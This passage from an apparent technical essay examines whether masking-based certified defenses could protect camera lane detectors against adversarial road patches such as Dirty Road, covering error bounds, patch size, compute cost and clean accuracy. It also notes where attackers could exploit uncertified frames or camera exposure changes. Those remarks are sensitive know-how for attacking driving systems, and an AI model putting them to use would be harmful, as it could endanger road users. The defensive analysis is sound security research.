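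Mask M qualifies because all its answers lie within Δ of the truth. Any other qualifying mask shares one answer with M, and that answer is within Δ of the truth. The midpoint is within Δ of every answer in its group, so it is at most 2Δ from the truth. With Δ = 0.14 metres, the error is at most 0.28 metres, which is below the local-road limit of 0.285 metres. The system would need such a bound at several distances to steer by it, and nobody seems to have tested this on a lane detector. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works internally, so the detector can include the thresholds and the curve fitting.

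Patch size is the hardest problem. For the camera described earlier, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a height of 1.2 metres, a 36-metre Dirty Road patch covers about 3% of a 1,280-by-720 image from 10 metres away. When it reaches the bottom edge of the image, it covers about 30%. The patch is 5.4 metres wide and the lane is 3.6 metres wide, so any black mask that covers the patch also hides both lane lines, which the real patch left visible. No training can recover lines from an image that no longer shows them, so the guarantee would fail for the patches that worked on OpenPilot.

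A robustness guarantee is more realistic for small patches. A patch one metre square and 4 metres ahead covers about 1.5% of the image, and a detector can infer a short hidden stretch of lane line from the rest. Such a guarantee would still be useful, because it would force attackers to use larger patches, which people are more likely to notice.

Speed is the next obstacle, because at 20 frames per second even the 36 single-mask predictions require 720 predictions per second, and the full set of 666 requires 13,320. The fast row-wise detector in Sato and Chen's comparison can make a little over 300. Using nine larger masks would require only 180 per second when all the predictions agree, but on the traffic-sign images each mask would then hide 19% of the picture instead of 9%. That makes it harder to certify an image and probably lowers clean accuracy.

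We don't know how much a certified defense would reduce a lane detector's performance on clean images. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, a certified defense for object detectors that reduces clean performance by less than 1%, but it covers only patches that hide objects. The equivalent for lanes would guarantee that the detector doesn't lose a line, but an attacker who wants the car to swerve would prefer to add or bend one.

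Certified accuracy also describes test images whose correct answers are known, but while driving, the system can't tell whether the clean version of the current frame would have been certified. Uncertified frames would probably cluster where paint is worn or traffic hides the lines, and an attacker could choose such a place. This clustering matters because a 0.9-second Dirty Road attack corresponds to about 18 uncertified frames in a row, which an attacker would almost never get if 60% of frames were certified and the rest were scattered at random. The guarantee also assumes that the patch changes nothing outside its own area, but a large dark or bright patch may make a real camera adjust its exposure, which would change the rest of the image.
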